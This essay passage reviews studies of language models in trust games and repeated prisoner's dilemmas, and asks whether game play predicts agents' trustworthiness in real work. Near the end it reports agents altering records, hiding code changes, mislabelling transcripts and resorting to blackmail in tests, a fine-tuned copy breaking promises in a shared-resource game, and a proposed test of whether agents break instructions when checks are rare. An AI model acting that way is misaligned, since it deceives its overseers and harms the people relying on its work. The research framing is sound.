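The calculated view predicts conduct from payoffs, but descriptions and training affect language models' play even when the payoffs stay the same. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured 20 models' assumptions about trustees. The researchers gave each model five past rounds of the investment game and had it predict what share of the tripled money the next trustee would return. They used its answer to generate five new rounds, gave it those, and repeated the process 30 times. The starting figures gradually lost their influence, leaving what the model predicts when it has little evidence.

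GPT-4.1's assumptions came closest to the share people return, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were below the human average of 37%. Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 play as the trustee after seeing one past exchange. Predictions from a formula based on its assumptions correlated with its choices at .82, but a formula that started by treating every share as equally likely reached .79, so GPT-4.1's choices evidently depended mostly on the exchange it had just seen. We learn more from this method about what models expect of others than about how trustworthy the models are.

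GPT-4.1's predictions also changed with the description of the trustor. It predicted that a trustee would return about 18% to someone cold and incompetent, 20% to a cold expert, 35% to someone kind but incompetent, and 45% to a kind expert. On a $10 investment, the kind expert would get back about $13.40 and the cold expert about $6, although the trustee's incentives are the same in both cases.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed the training itself. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on thousands of invented articles and reports about how people use AI assistants. For some copies the documents described users who mostly want to help others, and for others they described users who mostly want to exploit others. The copies then played as trustors with $10, after reading a record of ten exchanges:

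| Who decides the repayment, and the record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user, generous record | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, generous record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

A trustor who cared only about the odds would treat a person and a device the same if they had the same record. The copies trained on exploitative users risked almost nothing on the person and most of their money on the device, which looks like an extreme form of betrayal aversion. Both kinds of copy expected about $15 back if they sent a generous AI-assistant user the full $10, but one sent less than half as much as the other, so expectations did not explain all their choices.

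Some of this pattern is specific to Qwen. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo. Copies trained on exploitative users again sent more to the device than to the person ($3.50 versus $1.50), but copies trained on helpful users sent the device even more ($6.50).

### Do they respond to the future?

If incentives keep an agent honest, it should cooperate more when another round is more likely. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six language models a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an earlier experiment with people. Each player got 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. With these payoffs, the threshold probability of another round is (100 − 65) / (100 − 35), or about .54.

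| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| .50 | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 2% |
| .75 | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 1% |

People cooperated more at each step. The models' average hardly moved between .50 and .75, although only .75 is above the threshold. Claude 3.5 cooperated almost always and DeepSeek-R1 almost never, so a change in the future could not affect either much.

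The models did respond to wording. They cooperated in 33% of games described as having no chance of a second round, but in only 16% of games described as having exactly one round, although the two games are the same. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning a possible future prompted the models to cooperate.

Other studies have found similar results, with exceptions. Anwar and Georgalos describe earlier work in which language models' cooperation changed little with the probability that the game would continue. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people, who cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28% when partners kept changing. No model's cooperation dropped by more than about five percentage points, though this is weak evidence because each model played only one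 run of 100 rounds per condition.

In the tournaments reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini became more ruthless as the chance of the game ending rose, and always defected when it reached 75%. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance rose from 10% to 25%, the opposite of what game theory predicts.

Newer models differ just as much when they know which round is the last. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro behaved like the selfish trustee who protects his reputation while it is useful. Claude's behavior fits a trained disposition better, though Affonso acknowledges that Claude may not have applied backward induction.

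Claude's 57% cooperation rate in the last round may understate its willingness to cooperate. Its opponents were fixed programs, some of which always defected. Over all rounds, Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and only 5% of the time after its opponent defected, so many of its last-round defections were probably replies to a defector. But Affonso ran only one trial of each combination for the newest models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

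Incentives alone are an unreliable way to make a language model trustworthy. They may restrain a model that plays like Gemini 3 Pro until it can predict when the relationship will end. A model that plays like Claude Opus 4.6 needs them less, but its users depend on the next version having a similar disposition.

### From games to real work

Results from these games matter outside the laboratory only if a model's behavior in a game predicts its behavior elsewhere. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) began with a much easier test, which was whether behavior carries over between different descriptions of the same game. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. Using some of the descriptions, they fitted a rule that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs. They then compared how well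 that rule predicted choices in a new description with how well a rule fitted directly to the new description did.

They scored the difference from 0, when the two rules work identically, to 1. Choices between lotteries scored .052, so those rules carried over well, but the trust game scored .525, as high as any game they tested. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this only slightly. Most of the models were small or old, and the strongest reasoning model in the study did not play the trust game, so newer models may do better. Still, if a rule fitted to one version of a trust game predicts another version badly, it is a poor basis for predicting how an agent will handle somebody's accounts.

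Average behavior that resembles people's is also weak evidence that an agent can be trusted. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's overall cooperation in a large networked game resembled people's, but its individual decisions followed different rules.

In one case from Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the trust game would have been a misleading guide to how well an agent cooperates. With no record to go on, both kinds of trained copy sent more money than the original Qwen model. The researchers then had groups of five agents share a lake whose fish stock doubled each month, up to a limit of 100 tons. Groups of the original model, given some extra training in using tools, kept the lake stocked for a full year in all five runs. When a copy trained on exploitative users replaced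 one member, all 15 groups ran out of fish, after 3.7 months on average. That copy broke its promise in 82% of the months after it made one.

In the trust game, the copies trained on exploitative users sent less than the others, so the game did detect a difference between the two kinds of training, but it failed as a comparison with the original. It also measured how much the agents trusted others, whereas the lake tested whether the agents were trustworthy.

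Delegated work allows kinds of misconduct that a money game does not. In 2026, Anthropic published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a change to computer code or mislabelled a transcript. In earlier tests, models had resorted to blackmail, a problem on which the company has since reported substantial progress. That progress evidently did not rule out misconduct in other tests.

To settle the question, researchers would need to observe the same agents in games and in work with real consequences. They could have twenty agents play repeated trust games as the trustee, varying the wording, the probability of another round, and the chance of being checked. The same agents would then handle real purchases or bookkeeping, with stakes large enough to matter but too small to ruin anyone. In some jobs, an agent could get a better result by breaking an instruction. The researchers would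 tell the agent that a reviewer would check either every job or one in five, and would record everything it did in both cases.

If the agents that cheat more in games when checks are rare also break more instructions when reviews are rare, games can identify which agents need watching. With twenty agents, the correlation would have to be above about .44 to be distinguishable from chance. More agents would be better, because versions from the same company may behave alike. An agent that stayed honest in both settings, however rare the checks were, would be good evidence that training can substitute for self-interest in keeping an agent honest. If conduct in the games did not predict conduct at work, users would have to judge each version by its record on real tasks, and keep checking its work while it built that record.
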